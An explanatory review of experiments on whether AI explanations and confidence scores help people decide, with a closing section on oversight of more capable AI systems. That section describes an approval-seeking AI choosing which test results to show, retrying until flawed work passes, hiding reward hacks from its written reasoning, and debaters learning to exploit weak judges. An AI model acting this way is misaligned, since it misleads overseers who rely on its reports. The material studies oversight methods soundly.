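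Guo and colleagues' chest X-ray example shows a third pattern. The images could add about 0.12 to the decisions inferred from radiologists' reports, nearly as much as the images were worth by themselves. But no type of explanation provided much of that gain, so doctors would have had to get it from the images. However, the researchers used a set of rules to turn the written reports into biopsy decisions, and the radiologists may have known more than the rules could extract.

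### Deepfake videos

The clearest example of people failing to use information they had been given comes from an experiment on deepfakes, which are videos altered or generated by AI. Groh and colleagues had 5,524 people watch videos and estimate how likely each was to be fake. The participants then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Guo and colleagues calculated how much of the available information value each set of answers contained.

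| Answers | Share of available information value |
|---|---|
| People alone | 15% |
| People after seeing the AI's estimate | 30% |
| AI alone | 65% |

These figures are for recalibrated answers, so overconfidence can't explain the gap. Someone who copied the AI's estimate would have kept the full 65%. People's revised answers had less than half of that, so when they combined the AI's estimate with their own view, they lost much of the information in it.

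Guo and colleagues also checked what seven visible features of the videos could add. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's answers more than the AI's, so the AI was already making better use of flickering. People were making better use of whether the video showed someone with dark skin. Seeing the AI's estimate barely changed how much the features could still add to people's answers, apart from a slight improvement for flickering. Guo and colleagues conclude that people were relying on the AI without processing the information behind it. But relying only on the AI would have given 65%, so people must also have been mixing its estimate with weaker judgments of their own.

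The experiment didn't include explanations. An explanation that pointed out a flickering face might have helped, but so might an instruction to give the AI's estimate more weight. The "available" information also covers only what the seven features and the recorded answers contained. A full analysis of the videos could reveal more, which would lower all three percentages.

### What the benchmarks can miss

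The full-record benchmark is an upper bound only for people who know nothing outside the record. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether adding people's decisions to the record raises the benchmark, by comparing R(x, D) with R(x), and using the higher figure. This detects private knowledge that already affects decisions, but like the earlier tests it fails in the two-coin example, where the explanation's theoretical value on this scale would be 0 instead of ½.

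Every distance on the scale also depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for needless treatment in the fever example were 15 instead of 5, the fever explanation would have no value by itself, and the blood-test explanation would add 0.75 in value to the doctors' reports instead of 0.35. The analyst can repeat the calculation for a range of thresholds, as in the earlier tests of Blackwell's order.

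The theoretical value is the same for every explanation, so it can't help researchers choose among them. Guo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because researchers can reject an unsuitable task before designing any explanations. The value of each explanation by itself does differ, but it may not predict which explanation will help people. For example, a statement of the model's overall accuracy gives no information about a particular case, yet it helped people judge hotel reviews.

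### What participants have to know

We can fairly say that people used information badly only if they could have worked out how to use it well. To do that, they need to know the payoffs and have either the probability of each state or enough information to estimate it. Suppose participants in a treatment experiment never learn that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as treating a healthy one. A participant who doesn't treat a patient with a 40% chance of being sick may have reasonably assumed that the two mistakes were equally bad.

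Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, to see how often experiments meet this standard. Of these, 39 set tasks with right answers, and all 39 concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way. Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information, seven in every condition and three in some conditions. Another four didn't report enough detail to tell. These figures come from *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, an alternative title of the paper that defined the elements of a decision problem earlier.

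Only seven of the 39 studies judged participants by the same scoring rule that determined their pay. In many of the others, the researchers measured accuracy as if 100% were achievable, when even an ideal reader would have made mistakes.

With a well-defined problem, researchers can look for more specific causes of a poor decision. Hullman and colleagues list four: starting with the wrong idea of how common each state is, misreading the display, updating beliefs incorrectly, and choosing the wrong action for one's beliefs. If the problem is poorly defined, participants may each be solving a different one, and researchers can't tell a mistake from a different guess about the goal.

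Such experiments can still measure an explanation's effect, even if nobody told the participants the payoffs. If researchers randomly assign who sees the explanation and accuracy rises, the explanation caused the rise. But if accuracy doesn't rise, the researchers can't conclude that people relied too much on the AI or ignored good advice.

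## Experiments that compare explanations with predictions and confidence

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers should randomly assign people to see either the AI's prediction and a calibrated confidence score, or the same prediction and score plus the explanation. If they leave out the score, they will credit the explanation with any improvement the score alone could have produced.

Researchers should also report how people did when the AI was right and when it was wrong. In a task with yes/no answers, let q be the share of the AI's predictions that are right, F the share of right predictions that people follow, and W the share of wrong predictions that people follow. Then

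accuracy = qF + (1 − q)(1 − W).

Suppose an explanation contains nothing useful but makes people more willing to follow the AI, so that F and W both rise by d. Accuracy then changes by (2q − 1)d. If the AI is right 75% of the time (q = 0.75) and d is 10 points, accuracy rises by 5 points. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped people see which predictions to trust. A rise in F together with a fall in W is better evidence, because greater willingness to follow the AI would raise both.

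Bansal and colleagues' experiment on review sentiment came close to this design, and it found that explanations added almost nothing to a calibrated score. Most newer experiments leave out the score.

### Pooled results

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into studying these two features.

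This evidence is weaker than a direct comparison because the effect sizes with and without explanations often came from different experiments, with different tasks, AI systems and participants. Those differences could hide a real benefit of explanations.

People's own ability seems to matter more. The meta-analysis describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by copying its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People who know a subject well may be better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

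In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since automated the process, using AI agents to find papers, screen them and extract the results. This version covers only generative AI. In October 2026 it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar, with g at 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of human and AI, though only 171 of the effect sizes allowed the second comparison.

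This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). But the same association would appear if explanations merely made people follow a good AI more often. The paper treats the finding as exploratory and reports no matching result for gains over whichever of the human or AI did better alone.

### Following more advice, right or wrong

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw a written explanation.

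With explanations, people followed 74.6% of the AI's correct verdicts, compared with 69.9% without. They rejected 37.7% of its wrong verdicts with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about 3 points to 65%, well below the 75% that people would have achieved by always following the AI.

Most of this gain didn't require people to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Explanations raised the share of verdicts that people followed by an average of 4.1 percentage points. If that rise had been the same for right and wrong verdicts, accuracy would have risen by about 2 points. The remaining gain of about 1 point is too small to distinguish from chance.

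The explanations could still be worthwhile. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the explanations would do harm overall only if the loss from following a wrong verdict were more than six times the gain from following a right one. But a statement that the AI was right 75% of the time might have had the same effect, as a similar statement did in the hotel-review experiment.

The same study tested persuasion more cleanly by also showing half of the participants two separate verdicts, one from the photographs alone and one from the specifications alone. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not these two agreed. Participants therefore could not use agreement to judge whether to trust the overall verdict.

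When the two verdicts agreed, showing them led people to follow more of the right overall verdicts (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but reject fewer of the wrong ones (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the two verdicts disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. People had treated agreement as confirmation. This was not necessarily unreasonable, since nobody had told them that agreement was uninformative, and in other systems it may indicate that the overall verdict is right.

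*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. Its 320 participants read short profiles and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

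Accuracy didn't differ significantly among the four groups. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the extremely persuasive explanations had less effect. In an unplanned analysis, explanations increased how often people followed the AI about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, and sometimes more.

These results are consistent with each other. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if people followed both its right and its wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which a study of this size could easily miss.

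Participants also learned the right answer after each decision. In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, explanations tended to be associated with good team results when people received this feedback. In this experiment, explanations with feedback were no better than predictions with feedback, although 20 test cases may be too few for people to learn which explanations to distrust.

An explanation can also make people surer of an answer without making the answer better. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 students solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation.

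| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction improved accuracy, but the explanation improved only confidence. After the explanation, accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%, when it was right. With so few students, the study could have missed a modest effect, and people who have already answered twice may not want to change their minds again.

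The researchers then gave similar puzzles to 100 other people, in five groups. The group without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. People who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw its probabilities for all the possible answers. That difference could be due to chance, and the two groups also used different AI models.

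A simple rule was 69.5% accurate, better than any group. It accepted the AI's answer when the top probability was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. This fits the folding argument, since the rule used the probabilities better than people did. But the researchers devised the rule afterwards, so it needs testing on new participants.

### Explanations that helped people correct the AI

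A third experiment by Cohen and colleagues had a very different result. They gave 80 students ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. To correct an error, a student had to reject the AI's answer and choose the right one.

| What students saw | Right answers followed | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
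|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points compared with the prediction alone. Students gained 16 of those points by following more of the AI's right answers and 8 by correcting more of its errors. Persuasion could explain the first gain but not the second, because persuasive explanations would have made students accept more wrong answers.

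The students could already read the whole question, so the explanations gave them no new facts. The explanations probably made the argument easier to follow and check, as highlighted paths did in the largest mazes. This is one of the strongest results in favor of explanations, especially since Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations of LSAT answers hurt people's performance when the AI was wrong.

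But the experiment was small, with only 20 students in each group, so the difference in correcting errors is between 38 and 22 out of 80. The paper also gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting errors, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them.

The probabilities were also a weak alternative, because ChatGPT-5 often assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers. Recalibrated probabilities might have helped more. No group saw both probabilities and an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show what an explanation would add to good probabilities.

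The content of an explanation may determine whether it helps people catch errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On some questions, the players on each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time.

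Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one match, one AI teammate supported the players' answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second answer, which was correct, because its explanation quoted the question.

The confidence scores were a poor guide in this tournament. Different people had built the AI systems, so 80% from one system didn't mean the same as 80% from another. When players chose an answer mainly because of its confidence score, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Players could at least check a quotation against the question.

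But this is a correlation. Every AI answer came with an explanation, and systems that quoted clues may also have been better at answering. Players mentioned explanations as their reason in only 4.4% of the revisions, and agreement between AI systems in 54.8%.

Quotations could also mislead people. Whether an explanation contained quotes was a good predictor of whether players would choose it, but right answers were more closely associated with coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question. Of the 57 features that Gor and colleagues examined, only grounding in evidence was among the six best predictors of both players' choices and right answers.

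### Highlighting information that people have missed

ILIV-SHAP, a method by Guo and colleagues, is meant to show people which parts of a prediction are new to them. Standard SHAP can give a feature a large weight even if the reader has already taken it into account. ILIV-SHAP instead shows how much each feature contributes to the prediction's complementary value, which is the value it adds to what the reader already knows.

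1. Collect people's unaided judgments of past cases with known outcomes.
2. Work out what the model would predict on average if it knew only some of the features.
3. Calculate how much an ideal reader who has people's judgments would gain from that partial prediction.
4. Divide this gain among the features in the same way that SHAP divides the prediction.

In symbols, the weight of feature i is

φᵢ = average over orders of [ILIV(g(S and i)) − ILIV(g(S))],

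where S is the set of features already added and g is the partial prediction. If people's judgments already reflect a feature, adding it changes the prediction but gives the ideal reader little or nothing, so its weight is low.

The researchers tested the method on 421 people who estimated house prices in Ames, Iowa. Each person estimated the prices of 12 houses without help, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. Everyone saw six features of each house. Four were easy to understand: the year of construction, the living area, the garage size and the number of fireplaces. The researchers disguised the other two, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, by calling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales.

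One AI model used all six features, with noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four that people could understand. The two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the six-feature model could add more to people's estimates.

People saw the prediction alone, with SHAP weights, or with both SHAP weights and ILIV-SHAP highlights. In one example, the display listed Feature Y first, although the number of fireplaces had changed the prediction by twice as much. The next table shows by how many percentage points people's average error fell between their first and second estimates.

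| What people saw | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Prediction and SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Prediction, SHAP and highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature model, the highlights reduced error by about one point more than the prediction alone, while SHAP weights by themselves didn't help. With the four-feature model, the highlights made people's revisions about one point less effective. That model used only features people already understood, so the highlights may have led them to count the same evidence twice.

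All six numbers were on the screen, so the highlights would have been redundant for an ideal reader. But the method assumes that the reader knows how the signals and the state are jointly distributed. Participants couldn't know how Feature Y was related to price, or how much of the prediction their own estimate already reflected, and the highlights gave them a clue to both.

Simple persuasion doesn't seem to explain the results. If the highlights had only made people trust the AI more, they should have had similar effects with two equally accurate models. The highlights also didn't bring people's estimates closer to the AI's. With the six-feature model, people's final estimates differed from the AI's by an average of 30% of the sale price with highlights, 21% with SHAP alone, and 23% with the prediction alone. A few extreme estimates probably inflate these averages.

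The evidence is less certain than the reported p-values of 0.002 and 0.010 suggest, because they were calculated as if the 840 estimates in the highlights group were independent, when in fact 70 people made 12 each. Averaged over all three displays, the six-feature model's advantage was small (6.24 points against 5.96) and not statistically significant.

The researchers created the missing knowledge themselves and describe the trial as a proof of concept. Telling people that Feature Y was the quality of the materials might have helped even more. Nobody saw a confidence score either, so the trial shows only what highlights can add to a prediction without one.

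### Learning from a miscalibrated score

A confidence score is a useful baseline only if people understand it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a planning tool with nurses and shift planners, who often misread the ranges that showed how uncertain its forecasts were. Explaining the tool's advice had no significant effect on whether they accepted the advice.

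A score can also help people learn something unrelated to the case. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the true answer after each one, then judged 100 more and saw an AI's prediction after each one. Finally, they judged cells without feedback or AI.

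The AI was right about 94% of the time. A third of the participants saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate model. Another third saw calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%. The rest saw only the labels "blast" and "non-blast".

Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration. The average squared gap between people's stated probabilities and the observed rates fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious AI, and stayed about the same in the other two groups. Most novices were overconfident at first, and those who saw the cautious AI began to give less extreme answers.

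They didn't get better at telling the cells apart than the other groups did. Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in all three groups. The researchers corrected everyone's answers for general overconfidence and compared them using Blackwell's order. The final answers were very slightly more informative than the early ones, with no obvious difference between the groups.

A fixed formula converts the cautious probabilities into the calibrated ones, so apart from rounding, an ideal reader would have learned the same from both. The novices seem to have copied the AI's general level of certainty without learning which cells were difficult. The cautious score helped because it corrected their overconfidence, so it might not help people who are already cautious. The experiment lasted only one session, so the improvement may not persist.

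A score adjusted for teaching can lead people to choose the wrong action in the current case if they take it at face value. The paper recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and clearly labelling any adjusted score.

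## Explanations given to overseers of more capable AI systems

An overseer is a person or a weaker AI system that must accept, reject or correct the work of a more capable AI system. Overseers often couldn't have produced the work themselves, and may never find out whether it was right. Developers then lack the known outcomes they need to calibrate a score or to incorporate an explanation's information into it.

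### The overseer's decision

Suppose an AI writes changes to a company's software, and the unknown state is whether a change is right. Accepting a right change is worth 10, accepting a wrong one loses 40, and rejecting a change is worth 0. If a change is right with probability p, accepting it is worth

10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

on average, so the overseer should accept only above 80%. If 70% of the changes are right, an overseer who knows nothing else should reject them all and earn 0.

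Now suppose the AI scores 750 of every 1,000 changes at 90% and the rest at 10%, and these scores are honest and sufficient. The overseer accepts the 750 and earns 3.75 per change. As shown earlier, an explanation computed from the same information can't improve this choice.

This limit doesn't apply to corrections. Of the 250 low-scoring changes, 225 are wrong, and the score doesn't show what is wrong with them. If explanations located every fault and made each repair worth 6, they would add 1.35 per change.

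An explanation can also improve the decision whether to accept a change if the score can't be trusted. An AI optimizing for approval might report 90% for every change. An overseer who believed it would accept them all and lose 5 on average, while one who ignored it would reject them all and earn 0. Perfect information about which changes were right would be worth 7, so an explanation could now add a lot.

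Even a score that the AI reports honestly may measure the wrong thing. Suppose the AI was asked to make a website faster, and its 90% score is the probability that the site will be faster without breaking. In one fifth of the high-scoring changes, the AI speeds up the site by deleting old customer records, which the overseer knows the company must keep. Only 72% of the high-scoring changes are acceptable, so without an explanation the overseer should reject them all. If the AI's explanations mention the deletions, the overseer can accept the other 600 changes and earn 3.

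Explanations can also make checking easier. Suppose a check passes every right change and 10% of wrong ones. If checking each change takes effort worth 8, it isn't worthwhile. If an explanation reduces that effort to 1, an overseer with no usable score can check everything and earn 4.8. With the honest score, the overseer would check only the 750 and earn 5.7 instead of 3.75. This is consistent with the limit, because the check produces evidence that the AI didn't have when it gave the score.

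### When the AI chooses what to show

An AI that seeks approval can mislead an overseer without saying anything false. Suppose each change has a 70% chance of being right and there are five tests for it. A right change passes each test 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, independently. If the overseer picks one test and the change passes, the chance that it is right rises to 87.5%, which is enough to accept it.

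If the AI sees all five results and shows one pass, the same result means much less. Almost every right change passes at least one test, but so do 83% of wrong ones. The chance that the change is right rises only to 74%, so the overseer should reject it.

| What the overseer sees | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One test that the overseer picked | 2.7 |
| One pass that the AI picked, taken at face value | −3.0 |
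| One pass that the AI picked, read correctly | 0 |
| One pass that the AI picked and one failure that an opponent picked, if there are any | 4.1 |
| All five results | 6.1 |

The opponent helps because its failure to find a problem can be informative. If the overseer knows that the opponent would have shown any failure, the overseer can conclude that there are none when it shows none. This is the basic case for critiques and debate, and it depends on the opponent finding the failures and revealing the ones it finds.

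In general, if a wrong piece of work passes a check with probability f, and the AI can make n independent attempts and show only the best, wrong work gets through with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies conversations in which a person checks an AI's claims and may make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly. If these rates are 10% and 5%, a false claim passes one round at most 15% of the time. If it must pass three independent rounds, it gets through at most 0.3% of the time. But if the AI can retry until it passes, a false claim could get through within five attempts 56% of the time.

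### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this as a boon for safety researchers, but reports that the written reasoning doesn't always reveal what the model thinks. Earlier tests showed that features of the reasoning can help predict errors even when it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. An overseer looking for misconduct relies on the model's tendency to mention what it is doing, which is more fragile.

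Training can weaken that habit. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for shortcuts, also called reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

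Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who counted only the mentions would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

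Reasoning that mentioned no shortcut also became weaker evidence of honest work. Suppose the model never mentioned a shortcut it hadn't taken, and took shortcuts in 20% of its solutions at the start and 25.2% at the end, a relative increase of 26%. When its reasoning mentioned no shortcut, the chance that it had taken one would rise from 2.7% to 10.9%.

In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, although we can't tell from one small run how large the effect would be elsewhere.

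### Critiques

Saunders et al. (2022) found that critiques written by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese et al. (2024) found the same for code. The models sometimes invented problems. Saunders et al. also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge decide if a stronger model's answer is right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. In the comparison condition, the stronger model argued for its own answer with no critic. The measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

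| Model that answers | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The Gemini result is especially relevant to oversight, because the judge could rarely have produced the answers it was judging. In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the software example, where 30% of changes are wrong and accepting a wrong one loses 40, an improvement of that size would be worth about 0.9 to 1.2 per change.

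Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after receiving a critique. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. The gain from Qwen3.5-122B's critic also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

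Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so an overseer with little time can get most of the benefit from one critique. But if the critic is reliably better than the judge, the judge could copy the critic's verdict instead. The critic's reasons are worth reading when the judge can check them, or when nobody knows how reliable the critic is.

The benefit of this kind of help has been harder to show in people. In 2022, Bowman and co-authors found that people who consulted an AI model did better on two sets of questions than the model alone or people without it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tried to repeat this in several fields where people were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. Neither of its two studies found an overall advantage from the assistance, even though people in the second could search the internet freely and some had a more structured form of help. The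 model was already very accurate, so people had little to add.

### Debate

Irving and co-authors proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer that may be wrong. A consultant can leave out the evidence against its answer, and in earlier experiments with people, such omissions caused many of the judges' mistakes.

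In results up to 2024, whether debate helped depended on what the judge could see. Khan and co-authors found that it helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Kenton and co-authors found that when the judge could see everything, debate had no consistent advantage over the judge answering alone. This fits the theory of information value, because debaters could give the judge new facts by quoting a hidden text, but when nothing was hidden they could only make the facts easier to use.

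In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text on 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words, and chose again. By design, about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

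| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but it supports debate less strongly than that suggests, because people started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing and ended only slightly above it. With about 90 people in the debate condition, guessing could have produced the final accuracy of 57.6%. The final 9-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The results for voting are more encouraging, and people's confidence after the debate was informative too. In the pooled debate data, 75.0% of judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right, compared with 61.3% of all judgments.

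AI judges gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A weak overseer can therefore lose correct beliefs by reading stronger systems' arguments, even when one of those systems defends the truth.

Developers can also use debate in training to decide which answers to reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debates made up of a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, and found less reward hacking than with ordinary feedback from an AI judge. But Carro and colleagues also describe a study in which debaters trained against a weaker judge learned to exploit its mistakes. Training rewards whatever persuades the judge, so it can teach a model to select evidence as in the five-test example.

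### Formal proofs

A formal proof is written so that a computer can check every step. It is the strongest kind of certificate because a false statement has practically no chance of passing. This makes f close to 0 in the formula for repeated attempts, so it doesn't matter how many failed proofs the AI discarded or how strong its incentive was to win approval.

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the proof-checking language Lean verified that the conjecture is false; a single counterexample is enough to disprove it. The proof uses Lean's standard axioms and skips no steps.

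The overseer can accept the theorem on the checker's verdict alone, without reading this proof or being able to follow it, just as a folded score can replace an explanation. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) therefore includes the question of whether the Lean statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden assumptions. The overseer needs to know the goal to answer this, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass the checker.

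The verdict also applies only to what Lean checked. OpenAI's six papers claim more, including that there are infinitely many of these unusual spheres, which the formal theorem doesn't cover. The papers also give a second argument for the main result, using tools that Kim Morrison, a former research mathematician, helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) notes that this argument has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", and invites people to help write one with their own AIs. Although Morrison knows the methods well, a plausible written argument from an AI was no substitute for a check.

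Overseers can't check most work this way. Nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a business plan good, and a proof about software covers only the properties someone thought to specify.

### Readings of a model's internals

An overseer can also look inside the model instead of relying on its written output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as city names.

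Someone still has to describe the features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B and scored how closely their descriptions matched reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, and closely related models did about as well. An unrelated model of the same size scored 70, and a related model almost nine times as large scored 64 or 74, depending on the setup. Copying the description of the most similar known feature scored 59.

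So a model may have some advantage in describing itself, and a more capable model isn't necessarily a better interpreter. The training rewarded descriptions for agreeing with existing interpretation methods, not for winning an overseer's approval. That removes one pressure toward descriptions that make the model look good, but the descriptions will also repeat any mistakes in those methods.

Guo and colleagues tested whether features help with a specific decision. They trained two models on online comments, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. An auditor saw an input, a model's output and one to five of the most important features, and had to say which model had produced the output.

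For an ideal reader, the value of the features rose as their number increased to three, then levelled off. By that point they supplied almost all the information available for the decision. The auditor, a language model (Qwen3-14B) simulating a person, benefited more gradually. Its accuracy didn't improve with one or two features, but rose by 2 percentage points with three, 3 with four and 4 with five.

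The fourth and fifth features were therefore redundant for an ideal reader but still seemed to help a limited one, like the highlighted path in a maze. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor left information unused, and they suggest interventions such as training. Real auditors might use the features better or worse than the simulated one.

An auditor can also combine weak evidence from many outputs, because whether a model was trained on toxic comments is the same for all of them. If an auditor were right 60% of the time on each output, and the mistakes were independent, a majority verdict over 101 outputs would be right about 98% of the time. Evidence about whether one piece of work is right doesn't accumulate in this way, because whether the next piece is right is a separate question.
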